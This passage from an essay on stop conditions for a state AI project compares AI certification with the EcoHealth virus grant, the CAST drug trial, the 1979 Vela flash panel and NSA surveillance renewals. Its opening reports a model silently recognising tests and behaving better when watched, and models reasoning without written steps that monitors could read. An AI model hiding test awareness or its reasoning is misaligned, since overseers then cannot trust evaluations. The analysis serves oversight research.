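Tests of an earlier Anthropic model provide some evidence that suspicion of being tested affects behavior. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a blog post by akulakov, summarizes what Anthropic published about that model in April 2026. In about 29% of test sessions, the model's internal activity indicated that it recognized a test without saying so, which means that counting only written suspicions can miss some. When researchers suppressed this recognition, the model cooperated with misuse and deceived people slightly but consistently more often.

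To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a certifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model misbehaves in 90% of tests when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and that a safe model never misbehaves. If the model suspects nothing, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 0.5%, below the 1% threshold for halting in the earlier example. But if a dangerous model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, a clean result lowers the chance only to 4.8%, so the project should still stop. At that rate of suspicion, a single clean result could clear the model only if suspicion changed a dangerous model's behavior in no more than about 11% of the cases where it arises.

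Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings so they can detect and counteract this awareness. It warned in May that without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

Written reasoning, which METR's team relied on to infer motives, may also become less useful. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. AISI's full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

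### Employees who think the models are unsafe

A company's own staff can see evidence that visitors cannot. On November 24, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some models had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, offer narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful models.

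OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Axios relied on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates. That number does not show how many employees think the models are unsafe or how many disagree. Many of the doubts were about release, and only some insiders wanted training to stop. But a company that continues training has implicitly decided that the risk is acceptable, and some people with access to much of the same evidence think that decision is wrong.

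A certifier could learn more by privately asking each technical employee for a risk estimate, and it could report the full range of estimates alongside its own finding. This would be especially valuable in a classified project, where an employee could go to prison for taking concerns about risk to a reporter.

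## A numerical stop condition on a US virus research grant

A numerical trigger can still be disputed, though one that anyone could check would leave experts less room to disagree. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, let a virus project it was funding continue on condition that work stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. Years later, NIH and the grantee were still arguing about whether the project had exceeded that limit.

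The grantee was EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. Its grant of about $3.7 million funded research on the risk of bat coronaviruses emerging in humans, and EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The fullest account is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH told the auditors that it does not believe the disputed work had any connection with the virus that causes COVID-19.

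### How the grantee came to propose the condition

In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other agent new or stronger abilities. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route.

In May 2016 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute in charge of EcoHealth's grant, read a progress report and suspected that the pause applied. It withheld the next year's money, due on June 1, until someone settled the question, so the default was to stop. But NIAID (2016) asked EcoHealth itself to supply, within 15 days, a "determination" of whether the pause covered its work and a detailed explanation.

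EcoHealth replied on June 8 that its altered viruses were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It also offered that if one of them exceeded a growth limit of one log (a factor of ten), or grew more efficiently in human airway cells, it would immediately stop all experiments with that virus, tell NIAID and help decide what to do next. On July 7 NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and made the growth limit a condition of the grant. The auditors' summary of NIAID's condition does not mention the test on human airway cells.

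The offer seemed sensible because it would not hinder the research if the viruses were as harmless as both sides expected, and it would give NIAID a second chance to intervene if they were not. NIH (2021) later explained that a tenfold increase was meant to prompt another review of the research aims and safety measures, so the review did not depend on proof that a virus was dangerous.

NIAID reviewed the grant again in 2018, under a new HHS policy on pathogens that might cause pandemics, and again concluded that the rules did not cover the work. It also rewrote the condition, dropping the express instruction to stop. EcoHealth now had to notify NIAID immediately if a virus grew more than ten times as well as "wild-type strains", and further research on that virus might need a review by HHS.

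### Who measured and who reported

The experiments took place in Wuhan, so EcoHealth could not watch for the tenfold increase directly. According to Kerr (2021), EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, told NIAID in June 2016 that he was relying on Shi Zhengli, a researcher at the Wuhan institute, to notify him if a virus showed enhanced growth.

EcoHealth proposed the threshold, and its subcontractor in Wuhan took the measurements. NIAID was the certifier, but it relied on EcoHealth to recognize first that a result might meet the threshold. The subcontractor had to report an unwelcome result to EcoHealth in New York, which then had to report it to NIAID, and each risked interrupting its own work by doing so. If each reported 80% of such results, NIAID would learn of only 64%.

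There is a reasonable case for self-reporting, because the people doing an experiment see its results first and NIH, which awards more than $30 billion in research grants a year, cannot put an observer in every laboratory. Federal rules make the main grantee responsible for monitoring its subcontractors. EcoHealth did some monitoring, and its staff met Wuhan staff in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019. But nobody independent of the project checked the measurements, and NIAID had no direct relationship with the laboratory that made them.

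### The late report

EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due at the end of September 2019 but arrived on August 3, 2021, less than two weeks after NIH asked for it. NIH concluded from the report that an altered virus had exceeded the limit. PolitiFact put the viral load, or amount of virus present, at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of the parent virus.

On October 20, 2021, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had "failed to report this finding right away" and gave it five days to hand over all its unpublished data. The World Socialist Web Site (2021), which strongly supported Daszak, objected that NIH made the charge without first checking it with EcoHealth.

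EcoHealth said it had reported the data as soon as it knew of them, in its fourth-year report of April 2018, and that the late report contained further analysis of the same experiment. NIH replied that a line in an annual report is not immediate notification, and that it could not tell whether the two reports described one experiment or two. The auditors agreed with NIH about notification, but they found no evidence that NIH had ever clearly explained how, or how soon, EcoHealth should give immediate notice.

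If EcoHealth is right about the date, NIAID had the data in April 2018 and still awarded another year's money that June. The 2016 wording would also have applied, so if the result did exceed the limit, EcoHealth should have stopped the experiments as well as reporting them.

The original laboratory records might have shown whether there was one experiment or two. NIH requested them in November 2021, and EcoHealth asked the Wuhan institute for them. The auditors saw no sign that EcoHealth ever received them, even though its contract gave it the right to examine the institute's records.

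EcoHealth said the fifth-year report was missing because NIH's online system had locked it out. The auditors found a draft begun in July 2019 but no evidence of a lockout. A letter from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024) quotes testimony that someone from EcoHealth had entered a wrong password about three times, which blocked one way of logging in, and that EcoHealth got in another way the same day. NIH was also at fault, because it took nearly two years to follow up on the late report when department policy required it to do so within 30 days.

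### Ten times what?

EcoHealth also denied that the experiment showed enhanced growth in the sense the condition meant. The "more than ten times" threshold is inexact because "growth" can refer to how fast a virus multiplies, how much of it is present on a given day, or how much is present at the peak. The result also depends on the test used, since a test that counts copies of a virus's genetic material will include particles that can no longer infect anything.

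Whether an altered virus grows more than ten times as much as its parent can depend on what one measures and when. Suppose equal amounts of two viruses start multiplying, and the parent doubles every eight hours while the altered virus doubles every four. The altered virus's growth rate is then twice the parent's. After four days the parent has doubled 12 times and the altered virus 24 times, so there is 2¹², or about 4,100, times as much of the altered virus. If both later reach the same ceiling, the ratio of their amounts falls to 1. Only the ratio of amounts on day four exceeds ten. In the real experiment too, the gap was large early on and the parent virus later caught up.

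Later descriptions of the condition differed. In *The New York Times*, Zimmer and Mueller (2021) described viruses growing ten times faster than the parent. The *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), addressed to a senior NIH official, said that a single group of infected mice exceeding the limit would be enough to trigger the condition. Members of the House Oversight Committee (2021) wrote first of "viral growth" and then of a virus "1,000 percent more virulent" than its parent. Virulence is the harm a virus does, which does not necessarily increase with its growth.

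Even with a precise definition, growth would not have measured the danger to people. HHS (2022) told Congress that a virus's ability to bind to a human cell receptor in a laboratory study or animal model does not show that it can infect humans. That is true, but it is a poor reason to ignore a growth limit, because NIAID could have growth measured early, when nobody knew what a virus would do in people, and crossing the limit was only supposed to prompt a closer look.

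NIAID could have prevented much of the argument in 2016 by specifying the test, the day of measurement, the comparison virus and the number of repetitions. A stop condition for a state AI project would need the same precision. A trigger set at "a tenfold rise in hacking ability" could refer to the share of test tasks a model solves, the difficulty of the tasks or the cost of each success. A model that already solves 20% of the tasks cannot solve ten times as many, so it could never meet the trigger under the first reading.

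### The audit and the debarment

The auditors did not assess the science, so they did not determine whether the virus had exceeded the limit. They concluded that NIH had missed opportunities to monitor the research more effectively and could have acted sooner with better oversight. They faulted EcoHealth for submitting its report late and failing to obtain the Wuhan records, and questioned $89,171 of its spending, mainly on pay, bonuses and tuition. They recommended that NIH define "immediate notification", and NIH agreed.

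The growth condition never stopped the project. NIH halted it in April 2020, more than a year before reading the late report. It first told EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute, citing concerns that the institute might have been involved in releasing the COVID-19 virus. Five days later it terminated the whole grant "for convenience". The auditors found that federal rules did not allow this reason and that NIH had failed to offer an appeal. In July 2020 NIH withdrew the termination but immediately suspended the grant, citing reports of serious biosafety problems in Wuhan. NIH could halt the project within days at its own discretion, but it had trouble doing so lawfully. A proven breach of the growth condition would probably have given it a firmer legal basis.

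NIH (2022) permanently ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant in August 2022 for "material non-compliance". In May 2024 HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding and proposed to debar it, which means excluding it for a set period. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for EcoHealth Alliance, Inc. (EHA)* (2024) lists years of letters between NIH and EcoHealth and both disputed progress reports among its evidence. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for Dr. Peter Daszak* (2024), issued six days later, also cites the inspector general's audit. HHS debarred EcoHealth and Daszak for five years in January 2025, more than five years after the missing report was due.

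### US rules since May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered research agencies to suspend funding for gain-of-function work that might be dangerous. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, 40 projects paused that year remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

A permanent policy followed on July 20, 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this by seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, which must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The definition sets no numerical limit. Research needs a special review if it has the "potential" to produce such an outcome, which means that experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Like the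 FRONTIER Act, the policy puts no figure on that likelihood.

The policy is much clearer about timing than the EcoHealth condition. Researchers who find that their work may meet the definition must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognize and report an unexpected danger can lose their current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

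Researchers must still make the first judgment about their own work by declaring in writing whether a proposal might be dangerous. An official at their institution certifies the application under penalty of law. A new government-wide review body examines proposals that might qualify and may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is safe. If it audited the full 25% and detected half of the false declarations it examined, a false declaration would have a one in eight chance of discovery. Someone who cared only about money would then have reason to be honest only if the penalty cost more than eight times the project's value. A five-year funding ban could easily cost a large university that much, but perhaps not a laboratory with a single grant.

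These audits check declarations made before funding begins, so they could miss a surprising result mid-project, as in the EcoHealth case. The policy also bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", which include China, according to 虎嗅网.

The review body's official label is "independent third-party," but the funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. Members must have no conflicts of interest. The funding agency makes the final funding decision and can override the body's recommendations.

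The policy gave the agencies until October 18, 2026, to create this body and until November 17 to issue guidance to research institutions. The 2025 suspension continues until both are in place, so any delay prolongs it. A delay protects the public if the research is dangerous, but it also lets officials who dislike the research block it without making any finding.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. Other experts warn that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Critics also question the pause on tuberculosis projects, since the disease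 spreads slowly and is treatable.

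## Two scientific panels: a heart drug trial and a suspected nuclear test

Stop conditions in drug trials are much more exact than the growth limit on EcoHealth's viruses. During a large trial, a board of outside experts compares the results with a statistical limit set in advance. In April 1989 one such board found that two heart drugs were probably killing patients, and the trial stopped using them on its recommendation. Ten years earlier, a White House panel of eminent scientists had considered whether a satellite had detected a secret nuclear test. It concluded that this was unlikely, and experts still disagree about whether it was right.

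### The heart drug trial

Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack die at about four times the rate of those who don't. In the 1980s doctors began prescribing two drugs that suppress these beats, encainide and flecainide, and many assumed that suppressing them would save lives. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test that assumption. The trial compared these two drugs and a third, moricizine, with a placebo.

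*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes how the trial's monitoring board worked. The board first met in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled. The investigators had planned to test only for a benefit, partly because they thought no board would let a trial run long enough to prove harm. The board made the test for benefit stricter and added a matching limit for harm.

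The institute normally appoints the boards for trials it sponsors, and the boards advise it. So the board was the certifier, but the institute had final authority to stop the trial.

### Stopping boundaries

Even a harmless drug will sometimes do worse than a placebo by chance. Statisticians measure the difference between two groups in standard errors, and one standard error is roughly the typical size of a chance difference. An ordinary 5% test raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which happens by chance one time in 20. But a board that applies this test at five evenly spaced points in a trial has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance would be 23% if each test used only new data, but each one also includes the data from earlier tests.

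A stopping boundary brings the total back to 5% by demanding stronger evidence at the early looks. In the version that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, the limit at look *k* of five is 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors:

| Look | Share of the data | Limit in standard errors | Chance of passing it at that look by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
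| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

CAST used a more flexible method, from Gordon Lan and David DeMets. The board decides in advance how much of the permitted rate of false alarms it may have used by the time a given share of the expected deaths has occurred. It can then look at the results whenever it likes. CAST allowed a 2.5% chance of a false finding of benefit and a 2.5% chance of a false finding of harm. The board called the limit for harm "advisory" because it did not want the number to bind it.

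This method can reproduce O'Brien and Fleming's limits or set less strict ones, and CAST's limit for harm was evidently less strict. By April 1989 there had been 33 sudden deaths among patients on encainide or flecainide and nine in the matching placebo groups. When two groups are about the same size, dividing the difference in deaths by the square root of the total gives a rough score in standard errors. CAST's score was 24/√42, or 3.7. O'Brien and Fleming's limit would have been above 5 at that point, when only about 15% of the deaths the trial's planners expected had occurred. Had deaths continued in the same proportion, the results would have reached O'Brien and Fleming's limit after about 20 more, some 16 of them among patients on the drugs.

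### How the board reached its finding

The board first saw results in September 1988, when one group had had three sudden deaths and the other 19. To stay objective, the board had chosen to see the groups labeled only X and Y, so it did not know which was taking the drugs. Because there had been so few deaths, it decided not to find out which group was which and to meet again in six months.

The difference already crossed the advisory limit for harm. But the hospitals had not yet reported every death. The complete figures for that date were 10 and 22, which would not have crossed the limit. If the board had stopped the trial at once, the evidence for stopping would have weakened as the missing reports came in.

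In January 1989 the center that compiled the data warned the institute that the gap had widened. On a March 2 conference call, the board learned which group was which. It asked staff to check that they had recorded the treatments correctly and to search the hospitals for unreported deaths. When the board met on April 16 and 17, the new data confirmed the danger, and the results for all three drugs combined had crossed the limit.

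By then, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died or suffered a cardiac arrest, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. DeMets and Friedman count all of these as deaths, but *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, includes non-fatal cardiac arrests in the same totals. The patients had been treated for an average of only ten months, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

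The board recommended dropping both drugs and told the institute the same day. The investigators heard the next day, and drug regulators in the three countries involved heard immediately. The makers then had to remove milder heart rhythm problems from the drugs' approved uses. In the final count, there were 63 deaths and cardiac arrests on the drugs and 26 on placebo.

The board had no clear evidence against moricizine, so the trial of that drug continued in a new form. Earlier, every patient had taken a drug during a short period before the main comparison, which made it impossible to tell whether the first doses were dangerous. In the new trial, some patients took a placebo during this period, which lasted two weeks. In April 1991 the board saw 12 sudden deaths on moricizine during those two weeks and three on placebo. The difference did not cross the limit for stopping the trial, so the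 board let it continue. Three months later the count was 15 to three, and the chance that the main trial would ever show a benefit had fallen below 10%, so the board recommended stopping.

A board that waits for stronger evidence exposes more patients to a dangerous drug. But doctors across the country were already prescribing encainide and flecainide, and weak evidence might not have persuaded them to stop. DeMets and Friedman therefore think no formula can replace the board's judgment about when the data are persuasive.

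### The flash of September 22, 1979

The US Vela satellites watched for atmospheric nuclear explosions, which a 1963 treaty had banned. Such an explosion produces two flashes. The fireball shines brightly until the shock wave around it hides the hotter interior. The light returns as the shock wave cools and becomes transparent. The second flash lasts about 100 times as long as the first.

On September 22, 1979, the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash somewhere in a region 3,000 miles across that included southern Africa and parts of two oceans. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, and other data had confirmed that all of them were nuclear explosions, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), a collection of declassified documents.

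The main suspects were South Africa and Israel. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) explains that confirming an Israeli test could have undone President Carter's greatest diplomatic success, the peace treaty that Egypt and Israel had signed six months earlier. A finding against South Africa would have complicated talks on its nuclear program and on the future of Rhodesia. Alan Berman, who was director of research at the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) when it investigated the flash, writes in *The VELA Incident* (2019) that a finding against Israel would have forced the United States to end all military aid to it. If he is right about the aid, confirming an Israeli test would have worked much like meeting a termination trigger.

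### How the White House chose the panel

The CIA first consulted three scientists, who found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. One of them, the hydrogen bomb designer Richard Garwin, put the odds at two to one in favor. On October 18 he suggested that a larger group of "skeptical critical experts" look for natural explanations, and named four candidates. Two senior diplomats, Gerard Smith and Henry Owen, also asked for a panel.

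Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed eight scientists in late October, including Garwin and three of Garwin's four candidates. Press made his friend Jack Ruina chairman. Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had once run the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

Press asked the panel to review any data that could show whether the flash was nuclear, to consider whether the satellite had malfunctioned, and to look for natural causes. The panel was not to consider politics or say who might be responsible. No published account of its instructions includes a standard of proof.

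The panel met three times before its May 1980 report and heard from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), NRL and others. Only some members had clearance for the most secret satellite data, according to Garwin's *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019). The panel also did not have NRL's full 300-page report, which reached the White House on June 30, five weeks after the panel finished its own.

### Why the panel doubted that it was a bomb

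At first the members unanimously believed that the satellite had detected a nuclear test. They changed their minds mainly because its two light sensors disagreed. One sensor was more sensitive, but both should have recorded the same distant light, so their readings should have kept a fixed relationship. That relationship held during the first flash but changed during the second. The panel found no such change in 12 earlier explosions that the satellite had recorded. The change suggested a light source close to the satellite, which would have looked different from each sensor.

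The panel also had little other evidence to support the satellite's reading. Air Force planes had found no fallout, and no other satellite had recorded a flash. The Vela satellites had previously recorded about a hundred signals that nobody could explain, which scientists called the zoo. The panel thought this signal was probably another. It proposed that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors.

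The panel said it could not calculate the probability but judged that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". One member told *Science* that the panel had begun at odds of four to one in favor of an explosion and ended at four to one against. Those final odds still imply a 20% chance that someone had tested a bomb. Under the rule for halting given earlier, a 20% chance justifies action if ignoring a real test would be more than four times as bad as punishing an innocent country. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it would be, and scientists had no special authority to settle that question.

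In January 1980, with the panel's tentative conclusions but not its final report, administration officials agreed that they did not know what had happened and would base policy on that uncertainty. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance decided to try again for a nuclear agreement with South Africa. The default was to punish no one unless someone confirmed a test, so Carter never had to override anyone.

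### The case for a nuclear test

Many government specialists rejected the panel's conclusion. Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* reports that the CIA put the probability of a test at over 90%. A Los Alamos scientist found "strong evidence" of a nuclear explosion, and the DIA calculated that the chance of a single meteoroid producing the signal was less than one in 100 billion.

That last figure applies to only one innocent explanation and doesn't rule out others. The satellite was ten years old and more than two years past its design life, so it could have failed in ways that nobody had modeled. Two analysts then at the Livermore weapons laboratory recalled that, unlike DIA, they had considered a test unproven. In a December 1979 study, the intelligence agencies assumed a nuclear explosion, but only because the National Security Council had told them to.

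NRL produced the most important new evidence. Berman's team of about 30 scientists searched recordings from underwater microphones and found a loud signal like those from American nuclear tests in the Pacific. They compared when it reached different microphones and traced it to the Prince Edward Islands, South African territory about 1,200 miles southeast of the mainland.

Berman writes that his team had a "preponderance of evidence" but not proof beyond doubt. By his account, the panel objected that the evidence fell short of the stricter standard, partly because a CIA sensor that should have detected an explosion had not. The two groups also disagreed about how sound travels underwater, which Berman thought the panel did not understand. Garwin replied that he had led a presidential panel on antisubmarine warfare for 16 years.

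Berman wrote his recollections 40 years later, and some should be treated with caution. He recalled that the flash came almost exactly ten minutes before sunrise at the islands' highest point. He said this was the standard time for American and Soviet tests and considered it a smoking gun. But two later researchers, quoted by Garwin, put the flash 2 hours and 24 minutes before sunrise on the islands. The height of the peak would account for only about five minutes of the difference. The evidence from the underwater signal does not depend on how close the flash was to sunrise.

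*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018) combined the acoustic evidence with tests on Australian sheep. The thyroid glands of some sheep slaughtered near Melbourne in the weeks after the flash contained iodine-131, a radioactive product of nuclear fission that mostly decays within weeks. De Geer and Wright found that the sheep could have grazed in the path of fallout from a small test in the southern Indian Ocean. They called the combined evidence a "strong indicator" of a nuclear explosion. But they had to reconstruct the acoustic evidence from letters and reports because the data were still classified.

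Wright and De Geer had challenged the panel's main reason for doubt in a 2017 companion paper, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. They pointed out that the two sensors' readings also diverged during confirmed explosions, though later in the flash, and that the panel's 12 comparison curves stopped before that stage. A memory fault had also erased the second half of the satellite's readings from 1972 to 1978, so nobody knew how its aging sensors behaved during a real explosion by 1979. They also argued that most debris from a collision with a meteoroid would have flown away from the sensors' field of view.

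Because this requires the sensors to have behaved abnormally, it weakens the panel's objection more than it proves that there was a bomb. On balance, the evidence published since 1980 favors a test. But in 2019 the panel's youngest member, Richard Muller, still put the likelihood of a nuclear event "as close to zero as it gets". Garwin also still thought an explosion unlikely, but wrote that the NRL report, which was still classified in 2020, might change his mind.

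### Was the panel steered?

In June 1980 Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, called the panel's report a whitewash "due to political considerations". Others shared this suspicion. The journalist Seymour Hersh later argued, mostly from unnamed sources, that the White House had created the panel so that it would rule out a nuclear test.

The most direct evidence is a remark that Ruina reportedly made in 1985 to Jerry Mullins, one of the Livermore analysts. Ruina said the panel had considered both a meteoroid and a nuclear weapon unlikely. Mullins asked why the panel had not assigned probabilities that added up to one. Ruina answered that his job was "to see if there was any other explanation than a nuclear explosion". Mullins told this story 34 years later, and Muller objected that Ruina's "glib statement" did not represent the other members' views.

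Carter's diary also raises doubts about how the White House used the panel, because it suggests he let a public finding stand that he did not believe. On February 27, 1980, he wrote of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb. Yet when a DIA study contradicting the panel reached the newspapers that summer, the White House responded by releasing the panel's report.

However, none of this shows that anyone put pressure on the members. Garwin saw no sign of it and wrote that he and the colleagues he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings. He had also at first held the opposite view from the one the panel reached. Press himself had asked NRL to investigate, and in January 1980 he urged officials to keep looking for evidence and leave open the possibility of a test. Even Berman, who believes the administration buried his report, called Ruina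 a decent man who honestly believed in the panel's findings. Nearly all the correspondence among Press, Ruina and the national security adviser was classified in 2020, so the written record could still change this picture.

The most likely explanation is that the members reached their conclusion honestly, but Ruina's understanding of the panel's job favored that conclusion. A panel whose job is to find another explanation can succeed by finding an improbable one. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a secret test in that region in a given year, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a meteoroid producing the same signal. Both are unlikely, as Ruina said, but once the signal has appeared, the test is 100 times as likely as the meteoroid.

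John Despres, who covered nuclear proliferation for the CIA, thought there was no need to pressure the panel. The government needed stronger proof to act than the intelligence could provide, and this suited it politically. An honest finding that the evidence was inconclusive would therefore have been enough for the White House.

### Repeated data, agreed limits and sponsors

The heart drug board had three advantages over Ruina's panel: it kept receiving new data, its limit was agreed beforehand, and its sponsor could accept any answer. Because the two cases differ in all three respects, comparing them cannot show which advantage mattered most, but the arguments over Vela give some clues.

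When the board saw a worrying result in September 1988, it had a placebo group for comparison and could wait for more deaths to confirm or contradict the result, though waiting put a limited number of patients at risk of dying. Ruina's panel had one flash to explain, and waiting could only bring more traces of the same event. A state AI project would face both situations. It could test a model many times, and would then need stopping boundaries, because a safe model that takes 100 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will produce about five alarms. But if a single strange incident occurred, such as an apparent escape attempt that nobody could reproduce, its certifier would have to judge from that one event, as Ruina's panel did.

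A limit agreed beforehand would have helped even with a single event. Before 1979 the government could have written down how far the sensors might disagree, which other instruments should detect a test, how much weight to give their failure to detect one, and what probability was enough to act on. Without such rules, each side could decide what counted as evidence after seeing it. Garwin complained that a DIA representative's method would have treated any random data as support for an explosion, while Muller accused the intelligence agencies of confirmation bias. The government could also have adapted the board's use of sealed labels by mixing the disputed signal with known explosions and zoo events, then asking analysts who had not seen the disputed signal to sort them.

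The heart institute could accept either result, since it had paid to learn whether the drugs worked. The drug companies would have been less neutral sponsors. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the philosopher Holman's argument that the history of these heart drugs is a case of massive sponsorship bias. CAST therefore shows that a board can stop a popular treatment, but not what happens when the sponsor badly wants to continue.

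A government that has staked its security on an AI project would be closer to Carter's position. It could reduce suspicion by letting an outside body choose the panel and by publishing the members' names, their instructions and the standard of proof before the panel saw any evidence. By contrast, the White House refused in January 1980 to confirm who was on Ruina's panel and asked the members not to comment on their findings, according to *Panel Still Considering Alternatives to Nuclear*.

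## The NSA surveillance program and the limits of inspectors general

Secrecy, which kept some of the evidence from Ruina's panel, also determined who could ask whether the NSA surveillance program was lawful. President George W. Bush started the program in October 2001. It would end by default unless he renewed it about every 45 days, and he kept renewing it for more than five years. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to approve a renewal. Bush renewed the program anyway, but eight days later he gave up one part of it.

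The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before intercepting communications inside the United States for foreign intelligence. After the attacks of September 11, Michael Hayden, the director of the NSA, told the White House that this process was too slow. On October 4 Bush authorized the agency to proceed without court orders. According to a working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), which later leaked, the agency could collect the content of phone calls and internet messages, and the metadata of both, meaning records of who contacted whom and when.

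### Who wrote the threat assessments

Each renewal began with an assessment of the terrorist threat. CIA analysts wrote it until 2003, when a new counterterrorism center took over. The director of central intelligence and the defense secretary signed it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, checked that the threat was serious enough to justify searches without warrants. The attorney general then certified the renewal for "form and legality", and Bush signed it.

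Congress later ordered five inspectors general to review the program. The Offices of the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes how the threat assessments used to renew it were written. The first analysts did not know what their assessments were for, so they had no reason to slant them toward renewal. But the CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph that recommended continuing the surveillance. According to the longer classified report by the Offices of the Inspectors General (2009), which the government has since released with redactions, he recalled that the paragraph's text first came from either Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, or David Addington, Vice President Cheney's counsel. The CIA's lawyers also sent back drafts that did not make a compelling case and asked for more information about threats,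 which could only strengthen the argument for renewal. Staff who worked on the later assessments called them the "scary memos", and no director ever refused to sign one.

The assessments may well have been accurate. Staff of the new director of national intelligence, whose office took charge of them in 2005, told the office's inspector general that the evidence readily supported them. The larger problem was that the CIA's assessments concentrated on what terrorists might do and did not routinely consider whether the surveillance had helped against earlier threats. Steven Bradbury, who later ran the Office of Legal Counsel, said the main reason for frequent renewals was to review the program's value and effectiveness, but these assessments would have supported renewing even a useless program for as long as al-Qaeda remained dangerous.

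Bush had signed 43 authorizations of the program by December 2006. Hayden and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, considered it valuable, but the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

### The refusal of March 2004

No law required the attorney general's signature. Gonzales said the signature reassured the NSA and the telephone and internet companies that helped it, and would be politically useful if Congress or an inspector general ever investigated.

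For the first 19 months, a single lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, wrote all the opinions supporting that signature. He argued that the 1978 law could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security. After he left in May 2003, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith reviewed his work. They noticed that he had not mentioned a section of the law that allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. Yoo had also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinions did not cover them.

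Philbin and Goldsmith nevertheless advised Attorney General John Ashcroft to keep certifying the program while they looked for a better legal basis. In December 2003 they took their concerns to Gonzales and Addington, who said they would "pull the plug" if the problems proved serious enough. The next renewal after January was due on March 11.

- **March 4.** Ashcroft agreed with his deputy, James Comey, that the program had legal problems. Hours later he went into the hospital with severe pancreatitis, and Comey became acting attorney general.
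- **March 6 and 7.** Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House that certain activities should stop. Gonzales and Addington disagreed.
- **March 9.** Gonzales asked for a 30-day extension, and Goldsmith refused to recommend one. Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives. At another meeting, without Comey, Cheney suggested that Bush might have to renew the program without the department. "I could have a problem with that," Mueller replied.
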